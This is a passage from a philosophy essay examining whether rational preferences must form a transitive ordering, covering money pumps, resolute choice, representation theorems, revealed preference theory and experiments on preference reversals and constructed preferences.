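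She would take the soup at the third offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between cake and soup, and she would take the cake. The first is then a choice between paying 10 cents for salad and ending up with cake, so she pays. She could have kept her salad for free by refusing every offer.

To see why this needs less trust, suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. Ana would then reach the second offer without having made a mistake, so she would still choose rationally and take the cake. But she prefers salad for 10 cents to cake, so refusing the first offer would be irrational after all. If she would always pay one cent more for a dish she prefers, she could end up paying over a million dollars at the first offer in a longer series.

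| Version | How Ana chooses | What she assumes about her later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Judges each swap alone | Nothing |
| Repeated offers | Reasons back from the last offer | She will choose rationally even after an irrational choice |
| Payment first | Reasons back from the last offer | She will choose rationally if she has made no irrational choice so far |

All three versions assume that Ana's preferences are stable and that she is willing to pay for a dish she prefers. They also assume that what she should choose depends only on what she can still get, not on earlier offers or plans. Gustafsson calls this last assumption decision-tree separability.

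### Sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen rejects that assumption. He argues that people can be resolute, meaning they can adopt a plan and follow it even when they would have chosen differently without it. In the version that puts payment first, Ana could plan to refuse all three offers. When she reaches the third, she keeps her salad even though she prefers soup, and she still has all her money.

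Gustafsson replies that preferences are supposed to include everything the agent cares about. If Ana still prefers the soup, everything considered, then keeping the salad is irrational. If adopting the plan made her prefer salad to soup, she avoids the money pump only because her preferences are no longer cyclic. She might instead care about sticking to the plan for its own sake, but Gustafsson doubts that merely having made a plan gives her a reason to follow it.

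In an essay on why people who deny objective moral truths might still do systematic ethics, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith isn't persuaded that it is irrational to keep a commitment that goes against one's later preferences. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can money-pump a resolute agent, but denies that rationality requires people to be resolute, because he thinks rationality applies to each choice and not to the whole series. He also doubts that cyclic preferences are irrational just because they leave a person open to exploitation.

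McClennen's reply seems strongest before the first offer, when the plan gets Ana her salad for free and reasoning backwards costs her 10 cents. It is weaker at the third offer, when she can take the soup with no bad consequences. The money pump fails if a good plan can give her a reason that still holds after the circumstances in which she made it have changed. Otherwise, the version in which she pays first is hard to escape.

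### What counts as the same option

Ana could also deny that she has gone in a circle. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. This person wanted a trip to Paris, not just to be at home, so the airline hasn't money-pumped them.

Gustafsson discusses a traveller who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The apparent cycle disappears if the traveller cares about cowardice, because staying at home may be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome. Staying at home then counts as two different options, depending on the alternative.

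Ana's preferences might fit this pattern. Suppose she minds eating cake when she could have had salad, because she would knowingly be breaking her plan to stay healthy, but doesn't mind when the only alternative is soup. She can then rank four options from best to worst: cake when the alternative is soup, soup, salad, and cake when the alternative is salad. But if she simply forgets her plan when she compares cake with soup, the cake is the same option in both comparisons and her preferences still form a cycle.

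If people could draw such distinctions without limit, no set of preferences would violate transitivity. Gustafsson therefore proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This seems reasonable, but it means we can't tell whether someone's preferences are transitive until we know what it is rational to care about. Carlsmith imagines an opponent who suspects that defenders of transitivity will redescribe the options whenever a counterexample looks convincing. Gustafsson's proposal addresses that suspicion only if we can decide which distinctions are rational without checking whether they preserve transitivity.

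### From no cycles to transitivity

Even a successful money-pump argument against cyclic preferences would not establish transitivity, because transitivity also applies to indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Someone who can't taste a single grain may be indifferent between every pair of neighbouring cups but still prefer the first cup to the last. These preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preferences.

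Gustafsson shows how such preferences can lead to a cycle among gambles. Suppose Ana prefers cake to salad but is indifferent between salad and soup, and between soup and cake. The canteen will draw a coloured ball to decide which dish each ticket wins.

| Ticket | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cake | Salad | Soup |
| 2 | Salad | Soup | Cake |
| 3 | Soup | Cake | Salad |

Ticket 1 is better than ticket 2 if the ball is red, and she is indifferent between them if it is green or blue. If she prefers any ticket that is better on one colour and at least as good on the others, she should prefer ticket 1 to ticket 2. For the same reason, she should prefer ticket 2 to ticket 3, and ticket 3 to ticket 1. These strict preferences form a cycle, so the exploiter can pump her with tickets instead of dishes.

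Carlsmith gives a similar argument for transitivity that doesn't involve trades. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One lottery gives an even chance of apples or pears, and another an even chance of oranges or grapes. The first lottery seems better, because apples beat oranges and pears beat grapes. But the second also seems better, because grapes beat apples and oranges beat pears. This person apparently has to prefer each lottery to the other, which is impossible.

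The argument assumes that only the chances matter, and not which fruits the two lotteries would give on the same toss of the coin. A person who anticipates regret would deny this. She can prefer the first lottery if heads means apples in the first and oranges in the second, but prefer the second if heads means apples in the first and grapes in the second. So the argument shows that someone with cyclic preferences has to give up another attractive principle, but she may have been willing to do so anyway.

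### Whether transitivity is part of what "prefer" means

Donald Davidson thought transitivity helps give preference its meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared preference to length. If "longer than" weren't transitive, it would be unclear what measuring length with numbers meant, so we have to interpret the phrase in a way that makes it transitive. He thought the same was true of "preferred to".

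But we can describe cyclic preferences with numbers if we assign the numbers to pairs of options, as the function v(x, y) does. Davidson's argument is more convincing when applied to all of a person's preferences. If Ana's choices formed cycles wherever we looked, we might doubt that she had preferences at all, but a few cycles among closely matched lunches give us much less reason to.

John Broome argues that comparatives such as "better than" are transitive because of what they mean. If preferences are mostly total evaluations, as Hausman holds, then Ana's cycle means that she judges cake better than soup, soup better than salad, and salad better than cake. If Broome is right, she can hold all three judgements, just as people hold other inconsistent beliefs, but at least one must be false. His argument doesn't show any such error in preferences that are only dispositions to choose.

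Larry Temkin denies that "better than" has to be transitive, because he thinks that what matters about an outcome can depend on what we compare it with. A problem in population ethics that Carlsmith also discusses illustrates the idea. Suppose we can measure how good a life is, and a life at 2 is barely worth living:

- World A has a million people at 100.
- World A+ has the same million people at 101, plus 999 million others at 1.
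- World Z has a billion people at 2.

A+ seems better than A, because it is better for everyone in A and the extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it is more equal and has a higher average and total. But many people think A is better than Z. On Temkin's approach, the gain to everyone in A may be decisive when we compare A with A+, while the loss of wonderful lives may be decisive when we compare A with Z. For someone who finds all three judgements compelling, giving up transitivity may be more acceptable than giving up any of them.

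The decision theorist Peter Fishburn rejected the requirement more generally. He thought that only some preferences are transitive, and that transitivity has no logical or moral basis beyond its usefulness in practice.

One reason to think transitivity useful is that preferences should guide choice. If Ana can have any of the three dishes, a cycle doesn't seem to help her choose, because for each dish there is another she prefers. Rabinowicz points out that a preference between two dishes concerns what would be worth choosing if only those two were available, so one or more dishes may still be worth choosing from all three. He calls a cycle benign if at least one is, and vicious if none is. A resolute agent needs a benign cycle, because otherwise she has no good plan to stick to.

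Rabinowicz also describes Jordan Howard Sobel's distinction between two senses of preference. In one sense, Ana's preferences reflect how welcome each dish would be given what she now believes. These preferences can't form a cycle, because degrees of welcomeness can be put in order. In the other sense, she compares two dishes on the assumption that she will get one of them. This assumption differs from pair to pair and may change what she expects. For example, if she assumes she will get soup or salad, she may conclude that the cook is focusing on healthy food today and expect a better soup. These preferences can form a cycle without any change in her actual beliefs. Chrisoula Andreou also distinguishes two conceptions of preference and thinks the distinction matters a great deal in debates about rational choice.

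### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's example of the self-torturer involves a cycle in which every step makes the agent richer. A man has a device in his body with 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he can leave it where it is or advance it by one setting, but he can never turn it back. Each advance earns him $10,000 and makes his pain only negligibly worse. He therefore prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on. By setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0.

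Foresight can save him, but in an odd way. Suppose he can't start again once he stops, and he would accept the extra pain of at most 300 more settings for the money they bring. From any setting between 700 and 999, he would continue to 1,000. At 699 he would stop, because 1,000 is 301 settings away. Knowing this, he would continue to 699 from any setting between 399 and 698, but stop at 398. By the same reasoning, he would continue to 398 from any setting between 98 and 397, but stop at 97. So if he starts at 0, he stops at 97 with $970,000.

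That seems sensible, but where he stops depends on where the dial ends. If the last setting were 903, he would stop if he were at 602, 301 or 0, so he would refuse the first $10,000 even though accepting it would cause him almost no pain. He could do better by choosing a moderate setting in advance and stopping there. But when he reached it, he would prefer to advance once more, so he would have to be resolute to keep to his plan.

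He arguably shouldn't have these preferences. Suppose $10 million can't make up for the pain at setting 1,000, and the harms of the steps add up to the total harm. Then the average step must do him more harm than $10,000 can make up for, so at least one step is not worth taking, even if he can't tell which. His defender can reply that the harms don't add up in this way, because a step he can't feel does him no harm.

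Gustafsson's discussion of sugar in coffee suggests a response. Someone can detect a difference between two cups that taste the same if only one of them tastes different from a third. Similarly, settings 500 and 501 may feel the same, but if 501 feels worse than 450 and 500 doesn't, the man has evidence that the step from 500 to 501 increased his pain. He must still decide whether to care about an increase that he can detect only by comparison with a third setting. If he should care, he has a reason to revise some of his step-by-step preferences. If only what he can feel from one week to the next matters, his preferences may be reasonable, and a plan would help him more than an ordering.

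### Whether the risk of loss is a reason to revise

Suppose Ana notices that her raw preferences form a cycle and wonders whether to change them. Carlsmith once liked the money pump as an argument for becoming consistent, but now thinks it overlooks what a person gives up by doing so. Ana can avoid losing 30 cents by keeping her salad, but she prefers soup to salad, cake to soup, and salad to cake. Wherever she stops, she goes against a preference she really has, and she may care about it more than about the money.

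The pump also doesn't show which preference she should give up. She might drop the weakest. Suppose she would pay up to 50 cents to have cake instead of soup, 50 cents to have soup instead of salad, but only 10 cents to have salad instead of cake. Dropping her preference for salad over cake would leave the ordering cake, soup, salad. But that preference comes from her plan to stay healthy, and on reflection she may value it more than the other two. To choose well, she needs to consider where each preference came from and whether she endorses it.

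The practical threat to Ana depends on how often she meets such trades. Carlsmith suspects that strict pumps are rare, and that someone who wants more money or influence might gain more by practising public speaking. Gustafsson could accept this, because his argument is about whether cyclic preferences are rational, not whether they lose money. Ana can reasonably ignore a pump she will never meet if she only wants to protect her money, but if she wants to be rational and accepts Gustafsson's premises, the rarity of pumps doesn't justify keeping cyclic preferences.

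### Whether agents will become consistent

Grace argues that inconsistent preferences tend to create pressure for change. Her subject is whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals consistently, but she intends the argument to cover other agents too. An agent may notice its own losses and reform, whoever shapes the agent may correct it, or more consistent agents may outcompete it. (When people imagine a single coherent agent behind their past choices, they may have another motive to become consistent.)

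In one of Grace's examples, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to evening visits only. The user now pays $6 for less than the original membership offered. An observer could always suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. Grace replies that whether there is pressure to change depends on the preferences inside the agent. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple are happy to stay, while the other are arguing about whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we should expect the second to move once the couple agree.

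*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the stronger claim that mathematicians have proved agents must maximise expected utility or risk ending up with something worse than they could have had. The best-known result, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy certain axioms, including completeness and transitivity. As the post points out, this result is not about such losses.

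One commenter responded with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap and never loses money overall on a series of swaps that returns her to her starting point. If she would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, then she must demand money to go from Z to X. Otherwise the three swaps would cost her money in total, as Ana's cost her 30 cents. The author accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles. The commenter had acknowledged that giving every swap a price implicitly assumes completeness.

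The difference matters when someone has gaps in her preferences. Suppose Ana prefers soup with a bread roll to soup without one, but has no preference between salad and either soup. She might swap the soup and roll for salad, then swap the salad for plain soup, and lose the roll for nothing. The post suggests preventing this with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. After giving up the soup with a roll, Ana would refuse the plain soup and keep the salad, which goes against none of her preferences. The post argues that this policy protects her from every pump aimed at such gaps, provided her strict preferences are transitive and she knows the offers in advance. Gustafsson would ask why she should follow the policy once the soup with a roll is no longer available, which returns to the dispute about plans.

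This objection doesn't refute Grace, who claims only that there is some pressure and admits that she doesn't know how strong it is. She notes that people have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years, and that it isn't clear whether an inconsistent agent should want to reform by its own standards. But the objection affects what we should expect the pressure to produce. Ana could remove her cycle without forming an ordering of all three options, by keeping only her preference for cake over soup and having no preference in the other two pairs.

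She could also keep all three preferences and adopt a rule against paying to get back a dish she has just given up. The rule would stop the original pump after 20 cents, and following it would probably be easier for her than ceasing to care about taste, her friends or her health. If people usually respond to losses this way, they will become harder to exploit, but their preferences won't become more transitive.

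## Whether a preference ordering can be taken as basic

Suppose Ana ends up with an ordering after all: cake, soup, salad. Her hunger, her plan and her friends helped to produce it, so it isn't basic in the sense of having no causes. Theorists who start from an ordering usually have one of three other claims in mind:

- **Explanation:** Ana's ordering explains what she chooses, and a theory of choice needn't look behind it.
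- **Measurement:** we can work out Ana's utilities from her ordering, without separate evidence such as how much pleasure each dish gives her.
- **Standard:** Ana's ordering determines what we should advise her to do, or what makes her better off.

One of these can be true without the others. For example, the canteen might predict Ana's lunches perfectly from an ordering that is a poor guide to what is good for her.

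### What the representation theorems deliver

A representation theorem shows that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can assign numbers to the options that match those preferences. If we know only how someone ranks dishes, for example, the numbers represent only the order. In the 1940s von Neumann and Morgenstern derived numbers that represent more than the order by including preferences between gambles with known probabilities.

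If we give cake a utility of 1 and salad a utility of 0, we can find the utility of soup by offering Ana a choice between soup for certain and a ticket that gives her cake with probability *p* and salad otherwise. She takes the ticket when *p* is close to 1 and the soup when it is close to 0. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.7, soup has a utility of 0.7. We can then predict choices she hasn't made. A ticket with equal chances of cake and soup has an average utility of 0.85, and one with a 90 per cent chance of cake and a 10 per cent chance of salad has 0.9, so she should prefer the second ticket.

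This works only if Ana's preferences among all such tickets are complete and transitive. They must also satisfy independence, and there must be some probability at which she is indifferent between the soup and the ticket (continuity). We can still choose the zero and the unit, as we can for temperature. Utilities of 20, 90 and 120 for salad, soup and cake would work as well as 0, 0.7 and 1, but the step from salad to soup is always 7/3 times as large as the step from soup to cake.

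These steps may not match differences in how much Ana likes the dishes. She might like soup exactly halfway between the other two and still insist on a 70 per cent chance of cake because she hates gambling. We can't tell from her preferences among tickets how much of the 0.7 comes from liking soup and how much from disliking risk.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Frank Ramsey had already shown, in an essay written in 1926, how to derive beliefs as well as utilities from preferences. He starts with a proposition that doesn't matter to Ana in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers cake to salad but doesn't mind whether she gets cake on heads and salad on tails, or the reverse. Then she must think heads and tails equally likely. Ramsey can now use the coin to compare differences in utility, because an outcome is halfway between cake and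 salad if Ana is indifferent between having it for certain and tossing the coin for cake or salad.

Once he has utilities, he can measure her other beliefs. Keep the utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0, and suppose she is indifferent between soup for certain and a ticket that gives her cake if it rains before two and salad if it doesn't. Then

P(rain) = [u(soup) − u(salad)] / [u(cake) − u(salad)] = 0.7.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem starts from preferences between acts, without using the coin. An act assigns an outcome to every state the world might be in. The axioms again include completeness and transitivity. If Ana's preferences satisfy them, there is exactly one set of probabilities, and one utility function apart from the choice of zero and unit, on which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Because an act can pair any outcome with any state, the axioms require Ana to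 have preferences about acts nobody could perform, such as one that gives her a dry walk home if it pours.

Savage's probabilities are unique only if each outcome is worth the same in every state. Suppose Ana is indifferent between a ticket for soup if tomorrow is cold and a ticket for soup if it is warm. If soup is worth the same to her on both days, she thinks cold and warm equally likely. But if soup is worth 2 to her on a cold day and 1 on a warm day, she gives cold weather a probability of one third, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. We could not tell which is right from any choice she made between such tickets.

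All three theorems support the measurement claim, but only for someone who already has an ordering of gambles and satisfies the other axioms. None of them shows that anyone meets these conditions. If Ana's preferences formed a cycle, we couldn't even choose a best and a worst dish for the ends of the scale.

### Why a utility function need not be a cause

A representation theorem shows that a person chooses as if she were maximising a quantity. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains that this quantity does not cause her choices. She chooses a banana over an apple because she prefers it, and the banana's higher number only records its place in her ranking.

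The ordering may not explain much either. Suppose Ana always takes whichever dish is nearest the till, and the soup is nearest, then the salad, then the cake. Utilities of 3 for soup, 2 for salad and 1 for cake fit a whole year of her lunches. If the canteen then swaps the soup and the cake, these utilities still predict soup, but Ana takes the cake, because she was choosing by distance.

Utilities could still correspond to something in Ana's head. If Pollock is right that people add up their likings for features, the totals help cause their preferences. But the evidence that they do this has to come from psychology, because someone who compared dishes directly and happened to be consistent would satisfy the same axioms.

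### Whether preferences are just choices

Revealed preference theory avoids the question of what causes preferences by identifying them with patterns in choice. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938 because he wanted a theory of consumer choice that did not rely on states nobody could observe. Its central condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires that if Ana ever chooses *x* when *y* is available, she never chooses only *y* from a set that includes *x*.

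If she makes some choice from every set of options and always satisfies the axiom, her choices fit an ordering. Suppose she takes cake over soup, soup over salad and salad over cake, which no ordering allows. These three choices don't violate the axiom, because each involves a different pair. But she must also choose when offered all three dishes. If she takes the cake, she violates the axiom, because she has chosen cake with salad available after taking only the salad when offered those two. Taking the soup or the salad violates it in the same way.

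*Reasons, Rationality and Preferences* (Yasgur, 2011) reports Amartya Sen's view that this consistency axiom makes sense only if lasting preferences underlie the choices. Without such preferences, it is hard to see what is wrong with taking soup today and cake tomorrow.

The theory also has trouble with preferences about things we can't choose. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Darcy's first proposal to Elizabeth in *Pride and Prejudice*. To predict whether he will propose, we need to know how he ranks being accepted, being refused and never asking. But Elizabeth decides whether to accept, so Darcy can't reveal a preference between acceptance and refusal by choosing one. We could ask what he would choose if it were up to him, but relying on hypothetical choices gives up Samuelson's original aim, because nobody can observe them.

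A further problem is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, describes two men who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. They make the same choice with opposite preferences, so we can't work out either man's preferences from his choice without knowing what he believes.

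*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that economists need to refer to an agent's beliefs, but only to specify what the agent is choosing between. Since Tony thinks Vesuvio is closed, it should not count as one of his options, so his choice of the other restaurant does not show that he prefers it to Vesuvio. Preference still consists in what people choose, or would choose.

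Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, replies that Tony and Vincent then no longer make the same choice, although an observer sees them walk into the same restaurant. To find out what Tony believes, the economist will usually have to assume something about what he wants. Hausman allows that Thoma could leave the study of beliefs to someone else, but he thinks a disposition to choose something if one believed it was available is already a mental preference.

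Thoma also argues that the preferences in decision theory can't be the ones people ordinarily have in mind. She might drink coffee one morning for its taste and tea the next to stay calm before a meeting. A ranking that holds in every context would have to distinguish coffee before a meeting from coffee on a quiet day, along with endless other cases, and nobody has a state of mind about all of them. Hausman answers that choices are no more detailed than states of mind. An economist who had seen her drink coffee on every quiet morning would still be surprised when she ordered tea for a sore throat. On either view, a ranking that never depends on context is an idealisation.

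Thoma's version survives the pizza example. It lets economists ignore why people want things, but so does treating preferences as states of mind, as long as economists don't ask what produced those states. The larger difference is that if "Ana prefers soup" only means that she chooses soup, it can't explain why she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds that we can also explain things without citing a cause, by bringing many of them under one pattern, such as a single ordering that fits hundreds of Ana's lunches. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, groups attempts to rehabilitate the theory into three strategies and rejects all three.

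Unifying many different choices under one ordering seems a real achievement, but we couldn't tell from it whether Ana has been responding to the soup or to its position.

### Preferences as total evaluations

Hausman's total evaluations include everything that affects a person's choices except her beliefs and constraints. In his example, Jill would like wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband to stay sober. In everyday speech we might say she preferred the wine but kept her promise. She preferred the water in the total sense, because the promise counts as part of what she ranked.

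The philosopher Erik Angner objects that people don't form their preferences by weighing every relevant consideration, and that economists don't suppose they do. Hausman agrees with both points. He says "total" is the opposite of "partial" and doesn't imply careful thought, so Jill's ranking could rest on a whim and collapse as soon as she thought about it. He had argued only that if anyone had a complete and transitive ranking of everything, they could hardly have got it without an extraordinary amount of weighing. Nobody has such a ranking, so the ordering in economics is an idealisation. It works tolerably well when the options are few and the context is fixed, as when someone is choosing a car from a short list.

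Angner also points out that leading post-war economists refused to say what lay behind preferences. Hausman accepts this as history but thinks these economists misdescribed their own work. For example, economists can predict that investors will value a company's shares differently after learning that it has settled a lawsuit, but only if they know what investors believe about the settlement and that investors want higher returns. If economists simply took the investors' ordering of shares as given, they would have no basis for predicting how it would change.

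Even in economics, the ordering of actions can be explained further, because it depends on a ranking of consequences and on beliefs about those consequences. Hausman adds that the model is very poor for understanding how people deliberate. If Ana judges the salad better but gives in to the cake, then in the total sense of "preference" she preferred the cake. This may be convenient for predicting cake sales, but it hides the conflict that a psychologist would want to explain.

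An ordering must be complete and transitive, and it is also hard to find one meaning of "preference" that supports both conditions. According to Yasgur, the economist Michael Mandler argues that the usual defence of completeness treats preferences as choices. If we offer Ana soup or salad and threaten her with something horrible if she picks neither, she will pick one. The usual defence of transitivity, the money pump, treats preferences as judgements about what makes her better off, since otherwise it is unclear why she would pay for each swap. But picking soup under threat doesn't show that she judges it better. Mandler concludes that rationality can justify either condition, but not both for preferences in the same sense.

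A defender of orderings could give up the claim that reason requires completeness. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* takes roughly this position, treating completeness as a limit on where the theory applies. If Ana can't compare two dishes, she can't choose between them for a reason, and the theory doesn't cover her choice. That is a sensible restriction, but it means we have to find out whether she can make the comparisons before we assume she has an ordering.

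### One disposition with many causes

Guala regards preferences as dispositions, not choices or states of mind. These dispositions depend on beliefs and can have quite different causes. Suppose Tony was once sick after eating pepperoni pizza. The next time someone offers him one, he feels nauseous and refuses. The time after that he feels fine, but refuses because he remembers being ill. Eventually he refuses out of habit. We can truly say that he preferred not to eat it on all three occasions without knowing which cause was at work, just as we can call a vase fragile without knowing how the cracks would spread.

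Groups can have preferences in this sense too. Guala compares a car buyer who prefers whichever of two cars is better in more respects with a hiring committee that votes on candidates two at a time. Both can end up with the cycle that majority rule produces. The buyer uses the rule to save effort, so presenting the cars differently might prevent the cycle. The committee uses it because the university requires it, so preventing the cycle would take new rules.

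Hausman accepts much of this. He now says that his own account covers only human preferences, and that those of committees, other animals and robots may have a different basis. On Guala's view, Ana's ordering can explain her choices even though her hunger, plan and friends explain the ordering, because the two explanations answer different questions. But a disposition explains her choices only if those choices respond to changes in the options. If Ana would take the soup at any price, however bad it was, calling this a preference would explain very little.

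When two causes produce the same choices now, we need to know which one is responsible to predict later choices. Tony might keep avoiding the pepperoni out of habit even after convincing proof that it had not made him ill, whereas he would stop if his refusal were deliberate. We can reasonably leave the causes out of a particular prediction, but that doesn't make the ordering the deepest explanation available.

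### Whether desires or preferences come first

If a person's ordering comes from the strengths of her desires, those strengths are more basic than the ordering. Pollock argued for this view on grounds of efficiency. According to Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference*, the argument is that a mind that stored basic preferences between pairs of options would need more of them than there are particles in the universe, whereas roughly 600 facts about desires could replace them.

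Schulz denies that efficiency can settle the matter. The saving in Pollock's argument comes from storing information about features instead of whole situations, and a mind built on preferences could do this too. It might store comparisons between features, for example that good taste matters more than a short queue, and work out its preferences between lunches when it needed them. Six hundred items form only 179,700 pairs. The comparisons would need some measure of strength to resolve every conflict between features, but it is realistic for a mind to be unable to resolve some of them.

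Fanciullo gives different arguments for putting desires first. He says you can want a glass of water when nothing else is on offer, but you can't prefer it to nothing without treating "nothing" as a second option. You can also want the water and want to catch your flight without preferring either, until you learn that fetching the water will make you miss the plane. And if you don't care at all about two facts, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 3 + 3 = 6, you can't prefer one to the other.

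Someone who takes preferences as basic can describe all of these cases. On this view, to want the water is to prefer having it to not having it, and to want to catch the flight is to prefer catching it to missing it. Neither preference implies anything about how the water compares with the flight. Someone who doesn't care about either sum doesn't prefer having either one to not having it. Fanciullo's cases show that people can want several things before ranking them, which counts against the idea that everyone already has a complete ordering, but they don't show that wanting is something other than comparing.

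Schulz still leans towards preferences because they help to explain certain patterns of decision. Cycles are an obvious candidate for such a pattern, since desires of fixed strength can't produce them. But the strength of a desire could vary with the alternative, which would make the two views difficult to tell apart by watching choices. On either view, the mind would have to work out a complete ordering of lunches from something simpler.

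### When choices and prices disagree

If an ordering is what we measure utilities from, it shouldn't matter how we ask about it. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that it matters a great deal. The following pair of bets is typical of those that experimenters have used:

- The safer bet wins $4 with a probability of 35/36 and loses $1 otherwise.
- The riskier bet wins $16 with a probability of 11/36 and loses $1.50 otherwise.

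Two bets can pay almost the same on average, such as $3.86 and $3.85, even though one is riskier. Many people choose the safer bet when offered both, but name a higher price for the riskier one when asked what each is worth to them. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants did this in every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from flaws in the experiments, such as a lack of real incentives. In 1979 they reported trying to remove these flaws one by one, but the reversals remained common, whether or not people's answers affected how much money they received.

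Suppose Ana chooses the safer of two bets, but says it is worth $3.50 to her and the riskier one $5. If she would be indifferent between each bet and its price, her preferences are intransitive. To her, the riskier bet is as good as $5, which is better than $3.50, which is as good as the safer bet, yet she prefers the safer bet to the riskier one. Alternatively, the prices she gives may not match her preferences. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman distinguished these explanations by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum between the two prices, such as $4 in Ana's case.

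| Safer bet or $4 | Riskier bet or $4 | What explains the reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Riskier bet | Intransitive preferences | 10% |
| $4 | $4 | Too high a price for the riskier bet | 66% |
| Safer bet | Riskier bet | Too low a price for the safer bet | 6% |
| Safer bet | $4 | Both prices are wrong | 18% |

For example, if Ana takes the $4 over either bet, she can't really have thought the riskier bet was worth $5. Only the pattern in the first row is a cycle, and some of those cases may come from careless answers. So preference reversals are poor evidence of intransitivity, although people have often cited them as such.

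Preference reversals are a bigger problem for the measurement claim. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman argue that people give more weight to the size of the prize when they price a bet than when they choose between bets, because prices and prizes are both amounts of money. Ana's prices for a list of bets would automatically form an ordering, and her choices between the bets might form one too, but the two orderings would differ. We could calculate a valid utility function from each. Calling the prices "too high" assumes that her choices show what she really prefers. That assumption is natural if we want to predict her choices, but less obviously right if we want to know what the bets are worth to her.

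### Preferences that people construct when asked

Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference only when someone asks for one, and that the question affects which considerations they use. In its modest form, this view is compatible with most accounts of where preferences come from. Ana might have stable likings for sweetness and health but combine them only when she reaches the counter. The bolder claim is that nothing about her determines the answer in advance, so a different question would have produced a different preference that was equally hers.

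An experiment that Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported in 2003 supports an intermediate view. Students first said whether they would buy products such as wine and a computer keyboard for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth typically offered about three times as much as those in the bottom fifth. (Later experimenters have often found much weaker effects.) Yet almost all the students offered more for the better of two similar products. They seem to have had definite views about which product was better, but not about how many dollars either was worth.

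Consistent answers therefore don't prove that an ordering existed beforehand. If Ana remembers the price she gave for the soup and sets her other prices by it, they will be consistent no matter how arbitrary the first one was. Constructing preferences doesn't have to produce cycles either, since she could construct a ranking of all three dishes at once and keep to it. But someone who constructs each comparison separately has no earlier ordering to keep the answers consistent.

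People don't construct every preference afresh. Nobody needs to work out whether they would rather pay $5 or $10 for the same sandwich. The more familiar the options are, and the more they differ in a single respect, the safer it is to assume that the preference already existed.

### Whether a true ordering lies underneath

Constructed preferences are a problem for anyone who wants to help people get what they want. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an example from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, in which customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever the director displays most prominently. Sunstein and Thaler say that these customers lack well-formed preferences, so the director can't give them what they would have chosen anyway. They say she should instead arrange the food to make the customers better off, as judged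 by the customers themselves. But those judgements may be no more settled than the choices.

A common solution is to look for the preferences people would have if they made no mistakes. In Sunstein and Thaler's version, these are the preferences people would act on if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues, following Hausman, call this approach preference purification.

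Taking a preference ordering as basic sometimes works well. Energy companies sell identical electricity on complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely call this a mistake, because they would all rather pay less for the same electricity. But in this case we already know the correct ranking from the prices.

Other cases have no such ranking to appeal to. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had just received the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. It seems silly to value a mug at more than twice as much because of how the offer is put, but that doesn't show which price is the mistake. In another experiment, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose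 in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Their hunger at the time of choosing is no reason to want a different snack next week, but it doesn't follow that they should have chosen the healthy one.

More reasoning power wouldn't obviously settle Ana's choice between the cake and the salad. She could know everything about them, attend fully to both and calculate without error, and still find that the cake tastes better and the salad is healthier. Complete self-control would let her stick to either choice, but she would have to make the choice first. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes a rational agent inside each person, who has consistent preferences and would act on them if a faulty psychological shell didn't get in the way. Nobody has explained how this inner agent forms its preferences. If Ana's preferences come from hunger, planning, values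 and imitation, removing these as sources of error might leave her with no preferences.

Hausman defended purification as a way to measure welfare, though he has serious reservations about using nudges as policy. In *‘On the Econ within’*, their reply to his comments, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

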